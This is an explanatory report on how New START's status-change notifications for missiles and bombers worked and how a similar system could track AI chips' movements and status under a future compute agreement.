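# New START Status-Change Notifications as a Model for Reporting AI Chip Movements

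## What New START limited and what chip notifications would be for

New START, which ran from 2011 to 2026, was the last treaty to cap the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Each government gave the other a full inventory of its missiles, launchers and bombers, known as the database. It kept the database current by sending a formal message, called a notification, when an item changed status or location. For instance, moving a missile out of its silo for maintenance required a notification.

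Some researchers propose international limits on the chips that companies use to build AI systems. Those chips also move, from warehouses into running data centers and out again when they break, so an agreement limiting them would need a way to track these movements. No state currently sends another such notifications about AI chips. New START is a useful model because two rival governments ran such a system for more than a decade, for weapons that both had good reason to hide.

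### The weapons and the three limits

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers that coasts unpowered for most of its flight. That threshold is based on the shortest distance between northwestern Russia and the northeastern edge of the continental United States, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the American government's commentary for the Senate. A submarine-launched ballistic missile, or SLBM, is the seagoing counterpart. A heavy bomber is an airplane of a type that can fly more than 8,000 kilometers without refueling, or that carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles. A launcher holds and fires a missile. It can be an underground silo, a large vehicle or a tube in a submarine. Bombers have no separate launcher, so the treaty's rules count the airplane itself.

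Most of the counting depends on whether an item is deployed. A launcher counts as deployed when it contains a missile, with exceptions for test and training launchers. A missile counts as deployed when it is in a deployed launcher. A nuclear-equipped bomber counts as deployed unless it is a test aircraft or is at a repair or production facility.

Article II of the *New START Treaty* set three ceilings for each side:

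- 700 deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together.

The U.S. Department of State traced these numbers to work that Defense Department planners did for the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy. The warhead figure includes the actual number of warheads on missiles, but counts each deployed bomber as one warhead. Negotiators settled on that convention because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the maximum load at 16 to 20 per bomber.

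Applying the counting rules to a few cases shows how much depends on status.

| Item | Toward the 700 | Toward the 1,550 | Toward the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo holding a missile with three warheads | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The same silo after crews remove the missile | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The removed missile, now in storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear-equipped bomber at its air base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same bomber at a repair facility | 0 | 0 | 1 |

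An ordinary maintenance job therefore changed two of the three totals, and putting the missile back changed them again.

### Why empty launchers counted

In July 2009 the two presidents set out to limit delivery vehicles and warheads. The negotiators added the third limit, the 800 ceiling, as the talks went on. According to the American commentary, it was meant to limit each side's ability to "break out" of the treaty.

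If only deployed items had counted, a country could have complied with the treaty while keeping 700 loaded launchers and building another 500 silos, left empty with their missiles stored elsewhere. On the day it decided to abandon the treaty, it could have begun filling those silos, while a rival with no spares would have had to build them first. Under the third ceiling, a country already at 700 deployed could hold a combined total of at most 100 empty launchers and non-deployed bombers.

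The speed of such a breakout depends on the weapon. *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the treaty's expiry, estimates that reloading 50 empty but usable American silos would probably take several years. Putting nuclear weapons aboard bombers could take days or weeks, though this mostly involves aircraft that already count as deployed. The silos were therefore a slower danger than the word "breakout" suggests, but they would still have given the United States a long head start over a country that had to dig new ones.

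New START did not limit the number of spare missiles, because a missile cannot be fired without a launcher. The negotiators capped launchers instead and had the spares monitored. Each spare had to carry a unique identifier and stay at declared facilities except when in transit between them. The two governments also banned systems for rapidly reloading launchers.

The older START treaty of 1991 counted every launcher as loaded, even an empty silo. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) gives the American example of 50 silos that had been empty since 2005 and another 50 since 2008, each still counted as if it held a missile with its assigned number of warheads. Such a rule requires little information about what is inside a silo, because the contents don't affect the total. New START's negotiators chose to count what was actually there. This was fairer to a country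 with missiles out for maintenance, but it created the gap that the third ceiling had to close, and each side needed to hear about every loading and unloading.

### From signature to expiry

The United States and Russia signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010, and it entered into force on February 5, 2011. Both countries had seven years to meet the limits, and both announced that they had done so by February 5, 2018. The treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years, which the two governments agreed to do in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

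Nothing has replaced New START. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep observing the treaty's limits for a year without verification, but the United States did not accept. American officials later denied reports of an informal understanding to observe the limits, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. DeCamp also found no sign by late September that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers.

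The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association's December editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), found that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China. AI came up only in general terms. Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed that guardrails for it were good, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

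### Live chips and stored chips

An AI chip is a data center processor designed to train or run AI models. Analysts often use Nvidia's H100 as a yardstick and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents." The chips are installed in servers, computers that commonly hold eight H100s each. Servers sit in racks, which are tall cabinets with power and cooling. A cluster is a group of chips, often spread over many racks, joined by a fast network so they can work on one computation. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a cluster.

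*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully drafted proposal discussed here. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (two ordinary servers, worth about $500,000 in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

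A less drastic agreement might cap the number of chips a country holds, or the number it may run in one cluster. Either way, its members would want to know which chips are live (installed and powered in a cluster), which are stored and which are under repair. For example, a company might have 80,000 live chips, 15,000 in a warehouse and 5,000 awaiting repair, for a total of 100,000. If it installed 10,000 of the stored chips in one month, its working capacity would grow by an eighth, but a declaration of totals would show no change. If the agreement limited live chips to 85,000, the company would now be over the limit.

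This is the breakout problem again, probably in a quicker form. Chips need racks, cooling and networking equipment before they can do anything, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, so an owner can show quite convincingly that a chip is idle by letting an inspector see it lying on a table. But an owner who planned to cheat could keep a warehouse of chips beside a hall of empty racks, with the power and cooling already connected, much like a stock of missiles beside empty silos. Fitting servers into such a hall is routine work for a data-center crew and is unlikely to take years.

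The comparison leaves open whether a chip agreement should count chips or the powered rack space that holds them. New START capped launchers but not spare missiles, and by that logic a chip agreement would limit rack space and only monitor stored chips. Scher and colleagues would count the chips instead, for good reasons. AI chips are expensive and specialized and come through a concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier to trace than floor space and electricity. An agreement that limited chips would have to count the stored ones too.

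Governments could also copy the 1991 treaty and count every chip as in use, wherever it is. Changes in status would then not affect the count, so much of the reporting would be unnecessary. The company in the example would be counted as using all 100,000 chips while running only 80,000, and it would object, with some justification, to counting the broken ones. The larger the share of chips idle at a given time, the stronger the case for accepting the extra paperwork and tracking status as New START did.

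### The purpose of a notification

Under New START, the two governments exchanged updated figures every six months. Between exchanges, the inventory would have gone out of date as crews pulled missiles for maintenance and bombers flew to repair plants. To keep it accurate, the governments had to notify each other of such changes, usually within five days.

Missile, bomber and warhead counts can drift enough in six months to mislead people. In the half-year after September 2013, Russia's count of deployed missiles and bombers rose from 473 to 498, and its warhead count rose from 1,400 to 1,512. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists judged that the increase reflected only a fluctuation in how many launchers were in service on the counting day, not a buildup. Outside analysts had to infer this from the totals, while the American government had a running account of the individual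 changes.

Notifications also protected the country that sent them. The Congressional Research Service explains that a spare missile at a site other than the one listed in the database was a violation. A country that reported moving a missile could therefore account for it if a satellite or an inspector found it at the new site. Without the notification, a routine move for repairs could look much the same to an outside observer as an attempt to build a hidden stockpile.

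A chip notification would serve the same purpose. A declaration in January might list 15,000 chips in a warehouse where inspectors find only 5,000 in April. The missing 10,000 could be in a declared cluster across the road or in a secret one abroad. A notification sent at the time of the move would give inspectors a specific location to check, though it would not prove that the chips are there.

Governments that wanted such a regime would have to design it in roughly the following order, starting from the treaty's own notification rules. They would first decide which chips and which changes of status to cover, since reporting every failed chip would require a very different system from reporting only whole clusters. They would then set time limits. Those decisions largely determine the number of messages, which affects how companies should report to a national authority, the government office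 that would collect their reports and exchange notifications with other states. Next, governments would decide how to check the reports and how to handle mistakes and missing reports. Finally, they would assess how much the messages would reveal about a company's or a country's computing power. If the messages revealed too much, governments could have to revise their earlier decisions so that fewer things were reported, or reported later.

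## How New START's notifications worked

New START specified when each government had to declare its inventory, how soon it had to report a change, and what each message had to contain. The treaty had dozens of standard message forms, but governments used just one of them to report most changes in status or location.

### The database and its updates

After the treaty entered into force, the two governments had 45 days to exchange their first databases. Both had to give figures as of the day of entry into force, so the two inventories started from the same date.

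Besides the totals for the three limits, the database gave the number of missiles, launchers and bombers at each base, the dimensions of each type of missile, and the position of each silo to within about a kilometer. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the inclusion of data in the first exchange did not mean that the other side agreed with it.

Each government sent a full update every six months. The first six-month period began on March 1, 2011, the first day of the month after the treaty entered into force, which is why New START totals are dated March 1 and September 1. Each government had 30 days after a period ended to send its new figures, so the September 1 figures could arrive at the end of September, when some would be out of date.

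Between updates, a government had five days to report any event that changed its data. These events included taking a missile out of its launcher, finishing a new silo, moving a spare missile to another facility, and using up a missile in a test launch. The message had to contain everything the recipient needed to correct its own copy of the data.

The governments declared warheads only in the six-month updates, not under the five-day rule. When a crew pulled a missile with three warheads out of its silo, the other country learned within days that one fewer missile was deployed, but had to wait for the next update to see the warhead total fall. Reporting each change in warheads would have revealed how many individual missiles carried, which inspectors could check at a base but routine notifications did not disclose.

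### Events with rules of their own

For some events, five days after the fact was too late or too little. The main special rules were these:

| Event | When the owner had to report it |
|---|---|
| A new solid-fueled missile leaves its factory | At least 48 hours beforehand |
| A spare missile or an empty mobile launcher moves between declared facilities | Within 5 days, as a change of data; the trip could last at most 30 days |
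| A heavy bomber visits another place for more than 24 hours | Once the visit passes 24 hours, and again when it ends |
| Conversion or elimination of a weapon | At least 30 days before it starts, within 5 days of the start, and within 5 days of completion |
| The year's planned conversions and eliminations | Within the first 20 days of the year |
| A missile launch | In advance, under a 1988 agreement; then within 5 days, as a change of data |
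| A major exercise with heavy bombers | 14 days before it starts (for one exercise a year) and within 48 hours of its end |

The 48-hour warning gave the other country time to point a satellite at the factory and watch the missiles come out. The message named the factory and listed the missiles' type, number and unique identifiers. A missile became subject to the treaty and entered the inventory when it left the factory. Other items entered at moments that were just as easy to see from above. A silo counted from the day builders installed and closed its door, a submarine's launch tubes from the day the submarine was launched, and a bomber from the day its airframe first came out of the assembly building.

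Removing a weapon from the inventory took longer. Conversion meant altering a launcher or bomber so that it could no longer do what the treaty limited. The United States planned to convert all its B-1B bombers to carry only non-nuclear weapons. Elimination meant making the weapon unusable. An owner who burned the fuel out of a solid-fueled missile, for instance, still had to cut the empty first-stage casing in two or make a hole in it at least a meter wide. For each conversion or elimination, the owner had to send one notification before the work began, another after it had begun and a third when it was finished, though one notification could cover several weapons. A missile in storage remained in the inventory no matter how long it stayed there.

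Bombers fly often, so New START required notice of a bomber's visit only if it lasted more than 24 hours, which spared both air forces from reporting every flight. For a visit abroad, the notice only had to name one of ten regions, such as Northern Europe or East Asia. The 1991 START treaty had required notices only for visits to other declared facilities at home, so New START required more reporting of visits, although it was meant to be simpler and cheaper overall.

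### The change-of-data message

The treaty's annex on notifications, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, contains 42 message formats, numbered 2 to 43. Thirteen deal with inspections, including lists of inspectors and flight plans for their airplanes. Six deal with missile launches and the data that missiles broadcast in flight. Only seven deal directly with the inventory, and one of those, Format 3, covered nearly every change that had no format of its own.

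Every message began with an identification line. An American message might carry the line ANC/SOA 21-0412/3. ANC stood for the American center that sent it (the Russian code was RNC), and SOA for strategic offensive arms, the treaty's name for the weapons it limited. The remaining figures identified it as the 412th American message of 2021, written in Format 3. Because each country numbered its messages in order, a recipient who got number 412 right after number 410 could tell that 411 was missing.

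The next field held references to earlier messages about the same matter, and the content followed. Suppose that on June 2, 2021, a crew moved a missile from an American silo to the maintenance facility on the same base. The sender could report this as two linked changes of data, one for the silo and one for the facility. The details below are invented, but the fields are those of Format 3.

| Field | First change | Second change |
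|---|---|---|
| Type and category of item | ICBM, with its type | ICBM, with its type |
| Location of change | Silo group, with coordinates | Maintenance facility, with coordinates |
| Launcher | Silo 07, with coordinates | Not applicable |
| Unique identifier | 4471, under "deployed" | 4471, under "non-deployed" |
| Change in number, and total afterward | −001; 49 remain | +001; 6 now there |
| Date of change | 02-JUN-2021 | 02-JUN-2021 |

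The format also had lines for a submarine's name, a changed facility and remarks, where the sender could give the reason for the change. The last line repeated the identification number to mark the end of the notification.

Giving both the change and the new total worked as a check, because the recipient could calculate the total from its own records and compare. If those records showed 50 missiles left in the silo group and the message gave 49, one side had made a mistake or a message had gone missing, and the two governments could sort it out while the event was still recent.

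The format allowed each country 9,999 numbered messages a year and changes of up to 999 items per entry. Those limits were generous for missiles, but the chip company in the earlier example, which installed 10,000 chips in a month, could not have reported them all in a single entry. Widening the field would be easy. The unique identifiers are a harder problem, because a sender who listed every chip would have to attach 10,000 of them.

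### The two centers

The United States and Russia exchanged notifications through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up in 1987. The American center is part of the State Department and has watch officers on its staff. According to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, the center regularly consulted its Russian counterpart, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe to resolve problems.

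All messages used Greenwich Mean Time, which avoided arguments between two countries many time zones apart about when a five-day period had ended. The armed forces had to get the information to the American center, which sent it to the Russian center in the agreed form, so the missile crew in the example would never have written to Moscow directly.

Some information did not go through the center. When a government changed the map of a facility, it sent a notification through the center, and its diplomats delivered the new map within 72 hours. The leader of an inspection team told the hosts in person which site the team had chosen. Format 43 was a free-text message for information that fitted no other format, and either government could volunteer more than the treaty required. Two other formats allowed a recipient to ask what an unclear notification meant and the sender to explain or correct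 it.

### One missile goes for repair

The missile from Silo 07 can now continue its journey. On March 1, 2021, the United States declared 651 deployed missiles and bombers and a combined total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed. If nothing else had changed that year, the counts would have moved like this:

| Date | Event | Message due by | Toward the 700 | Toward the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
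| June 1 | The missile is in its silo | No message | 651 | 800 |
| June 2 | A crew removes it and takes it to the maintenance facility | June 7 | 650 | 800 |
| June 14–17 | It travels to a repair facility | June 19 | 650 | 800 |
| September 13–15 | It travels back to the base | September 18 | 650 | 800 |
| September 20 | A crew returns it to the silo | September 25 | 651 | 800 |

In the first message, set out above, the United States reported the removal, telling the Russians that missile 4471 was no longer deployed and that Silo 07 was empty. The second message would have subtracted one missile from the maintenance facility and added one to the repair facility, with the first message's number in the reference field. Because the trip took only three days, one message could cover both the departure and the arrival. On a longer trip, the five-day deadline for reporting the departure might have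 passed before the missile arrived, and the sender would probably have needed a separate message for the arrival.

The third message reversed the second, and the fourth reversed the first. A single repair produced four messages, but only the first and last changed a count that the treaty limited. The Russians learned the missile's location from the other two.

The 800 count did not change, because it included empty silos. To lower it, the United States would have had to convert or eliminate Silo 07 under the slower procedure, which began with at least 30 days' notice.

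The full update had to show the position on September 1, when the missile was still away for repair, but it could arrive as late as the end of the month. By then the Russians might already have received the September 25 message that the missile was back in its silo. Anyone keeping the database had to sort the information by the date of the event, not the date it arrived, or the update would have overwritten the newer information from September 25.

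The crew could also have put a spare missile into Silo 07 while it waited. The count toward the 700 limit would have returned to 651 as soon as the spare was installed. Only the unique identifiers would have shown that the silo held a different missile than on June 1, and that missile 4471 was now the spare.

American missiles travel in stages, and for such missiles the treaty counted the first stage as the missile. The United States therefore did not have to notify Russia when it sent an upper stage to a workshop by itself.

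Real counts behaved much as in the example. In the six months to March 2021, the number of deployed American missiles and bombers fell by 24 while the combined total stayed at 800, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021). The analysis attributed the drop to launchers moving in and out of maintenance. From September 2022 to March 2023, the deployed count rose from 659 to 662, while the combined total was 800 on both dates, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023).

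### Identifiers, places and labels

Missiles and bombers had unique identifiers, but launchers did not. A silo cannot move, so its coordinates identify it, and a submarine's launch tubes belong to a named boat. The vehicles that carry Russia's mobile missiles do move, but the treaty still had each side track them by number, type and location, without individual codes. If chip reporting followed this pattern, a server rack bolted to the floor of a data center could be identified by its address, while the chips inside it would need their own codes.

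A missile's status depended on whether it was in a launcher, while a bomber's depended on its location. A nuclear-equipped bomber counted as non-deployed at a repair facility, even if it was fit to fly, and as deployed at its own air base, even if it had a broken engine. The 1991 treaty had treated every nuclear-equipped bomber as deployed, apart from test aircraft. New START's rule allowed out-of-service bombers to count as non-deployed without anyone having to judge their condition, because the two sides only had to agree on where each aircraft was.

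That made the meaning of "repair facility" important, but a place was a repair facility only if the owner declared it to be one. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* calls the rest of the definition, that the facility be outside an air base, only a guideline. An owner could declare a site as a repair facility even if it also did other work, or put a site that did repairs into a different category. The negotiators allowed this to avoid making a country declare the same site several times, or declare workshops that could repair missiles but had nothing to do with the treaty. By contrast, any place that met the definition of a production facility had to appear in the database as one.

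In principle, a country near the 700 limit could have lowered its count by declaring a large hangar to be a repair facility and parking bombers there. It would have gained little, because the bombers would still have counted toward the 800 limit, the other side would have seen the hangar's label in the database, and a country could not keep treaty-limited weapons at an undeclared site. The temptation would be greater with chips if an agreement limited only live ones, because a company could then lower its count by moving chips into a building it called a repair center.

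The database recorded two locations for every bomber, the base that supported its routine operations and the place where it was at the time. A bomber at home was listed under the same base for both. A bomber visiting another base was listed as "located" there and "based" at home. Only the "based" entries counted toward the limits, so a visiting bomber still counted exactly once. American bombers awaiting destruction at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona stayed listed under their home bases as deployed aircraft until they were destroyed, so flying them there did not by itself lower the American count.

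Submarines were treated differently. A submarine in a shipyard for overhaul stayed in the database under its home base, although both governments knew it was elsewhere. Listing the shipyard could have opened it to inspection, and the governments did not think they could hide the sensitive equipment there from inspectors. They accepted the less accurate entry because submarines are large and easy to see in port, so satellites can generally keep track of them. The 1991 treaty had the same arrangement.

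Russian missiles sent to the Leninsk test range in Kazakhstan also remained listed at the facility they had left. Leninsk was outside Russia and was not a declared facility, but Russia had to report each movement to or from it within five days, so the Americans still knew where the missiles had gone. They relied on their satellites to know where a submarine had gone for overhaul.

### What the two countries sent

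By February 1, 2023, just under twelve years after the treaty entered into force, the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications and carried out 328 inspections. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, reports these State Department figures. That is about 2,100 notifications a year for both sides together, or roughly six a day.

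The two countries exchanged a modest number of messages for the size of their nuclear arsenals, about 1.4 a year for each launcher or bomber. In their latest declarations at the time, the United States had 800 launchers and bombers and Russia had 759. The ratio is only a rough guide to how often these weapons changed status, because it includes messages about inspections, meetings and launches. Many of the other messages concerned spare missiles, which are not among the 1,559 launchers and bombers.

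Inspections probably accounted for little of the traffic. Each country could make up to 18 a year, and a visit typically needed a notice of intent, a flight plan and an approval of the flight plan. At three messages per inspection, the maximum of 36 inspections would produce only 108 messages a year, plus some for updating the lists of inspectors. The pandemic allows a crude test, because inspections stopped in the spring of 2020 and did not resume. The Federation of American Scientists reported a running total of 21,727 notifications in 2021, nearly 860 of them since the previous September, which was somewhat slower than usual. Over the following two years or so, still with no inspections, the total grew by another 3,722, which is close to the usual pace.

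In the six months to March 2021, the United States and Russia exchanged nearly 860 notifications, but the US total of deployed missiles and bombers had a net fall of only 24 and the Russian total a net rise of 7. Most of the notifications therefore probably concerned events that canceled each other out or did not affect the published totals.

Both countries stopped sending notifications before the treaty ended. Russia stopped sending treaty data and notifications on February 28, 2023, including those about weapons it was converting or eliminating, according to the U.S. State Department (2025). The United States continued its own notifications for about three more months, then suspended them in June. When it announced the suspension, the U.S. State Department (2023) explained that most notifications existed to help each side verify the other's compliance, especially in combination with inspections.

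The United States continued to announce its missile launches and major bomber exercises, as separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 also required. When it suspended its participation, Russia had promised to keep exchanging launch notices. A country that detects an unannounced missile launch may mistake it for an attack, so both governments had a reason to keep sending those notices after they had stopped reporting which silos were empty.

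## Deciding which chips and which changes of status to report

Before a company can report that a chip has moved, governments have to agree on what counts as one item. New START's negotiators had the same problem with missiles. They counted American missiles by the first stage, but other missiles travel fully assembled in a launch canister, the tube they are fired from. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a canister counted as holding a missile from the time it first left the plant that loaded it until someone fired the missile or took it out for elimination. The two sides could therefore count canisters without opening them.

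Data-center crews also handle AI chips in units of different sizes, and a chip that leaves a server as part of one unit may come back as part of another.

### Chip, board, server, rack or site

The smallest part that crews normally replace is a single chip with its heat sink attached. Lenovo's *Remove an H100 GPU*, written for a server with eight of these chips, instructs crews to treat the two as one part and never separate them. The eight chips sit on a baseboard, a large circuit board that connects them. With the newer B200 chip, crews can also take out the baseboard with its chips still attached. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex* describes two people lifting out the whole unit, which may then be sent back for repair. If only the baseboard is faulty, crews follow Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* and take the chips off one by one, so the chips don't go with the old board.

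Racks are larger still. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs, which sit in 18 trays according to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*. Crews can replace many of its parts separately, including the network switch trays and power supplies covered in Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures*, so a rack can stay in place while much of its hardware changes.

Counting sites would take the least paperwork and reveal the least about a company. But a site's total stays the same if 5,000 chips leave and 5,000 others arrive, so it can't be used to track chips from place to place. An inspector can count racks on foot, but one rack may hold 72 chips and another 16. Servers are more uniform, and companies already buy and install chips by the server, but a server would still count as one after some or all of its chips had been removed. Counting boards would suit repairs, since the board is often the part that gets shipped,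 but crews can move chips between boards. Only the chip remains the same item throughout, and it does the computing that an agreement would limit, though the large number of chips makes them harder to report.

Governments could count chips in the database but let companies report the largest unit that moved in one piece. They could adapt the treaty's canister rule and treat a server or board as holding the chips the database lists for it until the owner reports a change. A company that moved a full server would then only have to name the server. The company in the earlier example, which installed 10,000 chips in a month, could send 1,250 server numbers, or 139 rack numbers if it used 72-chip racks.

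Governments could cap the total number of H100-equivalents while companies report physical chips, with an agreed conversion rate for each model. The H100-equivalent is a unit of account rather than a physical item, which is also how the American commentary describes a New START warhead. A bomber could therefore count as one warhead whatever it could carry.

New chip models would also need a rate. Under New START, a missile counted as a new type if, for instance, its first stage was more than 3 percent longer or wider than those of earlier types. The negotiators chose that threshold to match the tolerance of inspectors' measurements. A chip's rate would have to come from the maker's specifications or a test run, because inspectors can't determine its speed by measuring its dimensions.

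The reporting rules should also count each whole package that plugs into the board as one chip. A B200 package contains two pieces of silicon, and an NVIDIA feature can divide one GPU into several partitions, each with its own index number. Without a shared definition of a chip, two owners with identical hardware could report different totals.

### What makes a chip live

An inspector could tell whether a New START launcher was deployed by looking for a missile in it, working or not. An equally plain test for a chip could be whether it is powered, connected to a network, or installed.

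Power readings look more useful for checking reports than for defining a chip's status. Power is the most direct sign that a chip could be working, but an operator can switch a server off before an inspector arrives and on again afterward. If power defined status, each switch would also count as a change. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include power meters among the sensors that could help verify how companies use their chips, but they find that using such sensors still poses unsolved technical problems.

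Network connections are closer to what a limit on clusters is meant to control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies fast communication between chips as a key requirement for training the most advanced models. Some evidence of connections is already available. A switch can produce a signed statement, described in NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, with an optional field for identifiers of the GPUs attached to it. An inspector in the hall would find connections harder to check, because thousands of cables run between the racks and an operator can join or divide networks in software without touching any of them.

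Physical installation is easier to see and slower to change. To reach a failed H100 in one Dell server, technicians have to undo ten screws, slide out the GPU tray and remove its cover. Doing that to a few thousand servers the night before an inspection would be a large job. A test based on installation counts chips that nobody has switched on, but New START counted missiles the same way.

Installation is the best of the three tests, and the rest of the design relies on it. Under this test, a chip is live if it is in a racked server with a power supply connected, even if no one has turned it on. The server would count as full unless its owner had declared it empty or partly empty. Inspectors could check that declaration by pulling out the tray.

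A chip is installed but unpowered if its rack has no power connection yet. An agreement that capped live chips should count these chips too, because electricians might bring a whole hall of them into use within days.

### Which changes to report

Apart from these two statuses, a chip can be leaving the factory, in transit between declared sites, stored, under repair, converted or destroyed. The triggers below are suggestions based on the treaty's rules, and no government has adopted them.

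| Change | Notification? | Nearest New START equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A finished chip leaves the factory | Yes, in advance | 48-hour notice before a solid-fueled missile left its factory |
| A chip travels between declared sites | Yes | Transit of a spare missile |
| Stored to installed but unpowered | Yes | None; a launcher either held a missile or did not |
| Stored or unpowered to live | Yes | A crew loads a missile into a launcher |
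| Live to stored | Yes | A crew removes a missile |
| Live to under repair | Yes, once a technician removes the chip | A crew removes a missile for maintenance |
| An operator clears a fault with the chip in place | No | None; a faulty missile in its silo was still deployed |
| A live chip falls idle, or gets a new user or new software | No, except for large rentals | None |
| Any status to converted | Yes, before and after the work | Conversion of a launcher or bomber |
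| Any status to destroyed | Yes, before and after the work | Elimination |

The repair status begins when an operator removes the chip from the server, because many faults don't require removal. NVIDIA lists several that an operator can clear by resetting the GPU or restarting the server. If companies reported all of those, the few messages about chips that had moved would be hard to find.

The rule for reporting a chip as destroyed should be stricter than New START's rule for weapons. The treaty treated a weapon as eliminated if it was disabled beyond repair, including when repair was impractically expensive. Whether a chip is too expensive to repair depends on who is paying. A company may scrap a chip it can easily replace, while a government that cannot buy new ones might pay several times the price to repair it. The owner should therefore have to crush or shred the processor itself, but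 could keep the baseboard.

### Idle chips, rented chips and new software

A live chip may be idle. NVIDIA's monitoring software measures how busy a GPU has been over a sample period of a second or less, so the figure could be out of date before anyone recorded it. Whether a chip is idle matters little if the agreement limits capacity. New START counted missiles sitting idle in their silos because of what they could do. But a missile can be fired only once, and it then leaves the inventory. A chip can work every day for years without a reportable event, so its notifications would show how much computing a company could do, but not how much it had done.

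Rentals are harder to cover, because a cloud company can give the same chips to a different customer every hour without anyone touching them. New START hardly had to deal with this, since each government controlled its own weapons. The nearest case was the physical transfer of American Trident missiles to and from Britain, whose submarines carry them. The United States had to notify Russia of these transfers and give each missile's unique identifier and location.

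A chip agreement could make the data center's operator responsible for notifications and require it to name a customer only when that customer rented more than a set number of chips for more than a set time. Without such a rule, a developer that had reached its own limit could rent another company's live chips without triggering a notification.

The same chips can also train a model in the morning and serve a finished one, answering users' requests, in the afternoon. Bombers could also change roles, but New START required a nuclear-equipped bomber and a non-nuclear one of the same type to differ in ways that satellites or inspectors could see. A change of software leaves no visible difference, so "training" and "serving" would not work as statuses. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the uses of chips that developers declare and ensuring there are no undeclared ones, for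 instance in hidden data centers. Movement notifications would help mainly with the hidden data centers.

### What conversion could mean for a chip

Under New START, converting a launcher or bomber let a country keep it without counting it. The first time a country converted a weapon of a given type, it had to exhibit the result. Each converted bomber then had to stay on the ground for 30 days, available for inspection. Missiles had no conversion procedure, so a country that wanted to stop counting one without launching or test-firing it had to eliminate it.

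The obvious part of a chip to disable is its high-speed connection to other chips. A GPU without one could still do useful work in a hospital or university laboratory, but it would add little to a large training run. Owners who had reached a limit could then sell old chips to small users instead of shredding them.

A software setting would not be enough, because an administrator can lower a GPU's power limit with one command and raise it again with another. The treaty's rule for destroying a bomber is a good guide. An owner who destroyed a bomber by cutting off a wing had to cut at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint, presumably so that a crew could not bolt the wing back on.

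NVIDIA already makes a permanent change of roughly the right kind to some GPUs of the H100's generation. It switches off faulty memory channels by programming fuses, tiny links in the chip that can be set once and never reset, and the GPU keeps working normally. The repair alters the measurements used to check the chip's authenticity, so NVIDIA warns that older driver software may reject a repaired chip. An inspector of converted chips would want a lasting mark like this that shows up in an electronic check. It is an open engineering question whether a maker could disable the connections of existing chips in the same way, and designing the feature into new ones would probably be easier.

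O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypted connections that could limit how many chips work together. Whoever controlled the encryption could presumably lift that limit, so it is more like a lock than a conversion.

### Serial numbers and built-in identities

The United States and Russia had to apply a unique identifier to every missile and bomber, but chip makers already apply one to every chip for their own purposes.

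NVIDIA prints a serial number and a bar code on each of its GPUs (NVIDIA 2023). Operators can also read the number without opening the server, either through the driver software or, on many servers, through a small separate computer that monitors the hardware. But the number belongs to the board that carries the GPU, and NVIDIA warns that several GPUs on one board may share it. Each GPU therefore has another identifier, its UUID, which is unique but does not match any label, so an inspector with only a list of UUIDs could not identify chips by looking at them.

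Printed numbers are also easy to copy. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how the H100 has an identity that is much harder to fake. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip's fuses and destroys all other copies. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip returns that number in a reply signed with a second key, which is certified with the secret key. The verifier can then check the signature against a certificate that NVIDIA issued for that chip. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can pass the check by replaying an old reply.

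A verifier also checks the certificate against NVIDIA's list of revoked certificates. Governments could ask NVIDIA to add the certificate of every chip that an owner reported destroyed. If one of those chips later responded to a check, the match would show that the report was false.

A chip has to be running to respond, though, so this doesn't work for chips stored in a warehouse. Inspectors there would have to rely on labels or plug a sample of chips into a test server. The database should list each chip's printed serial number and built-in identity together, which would also help expose labels moved to a different chip.

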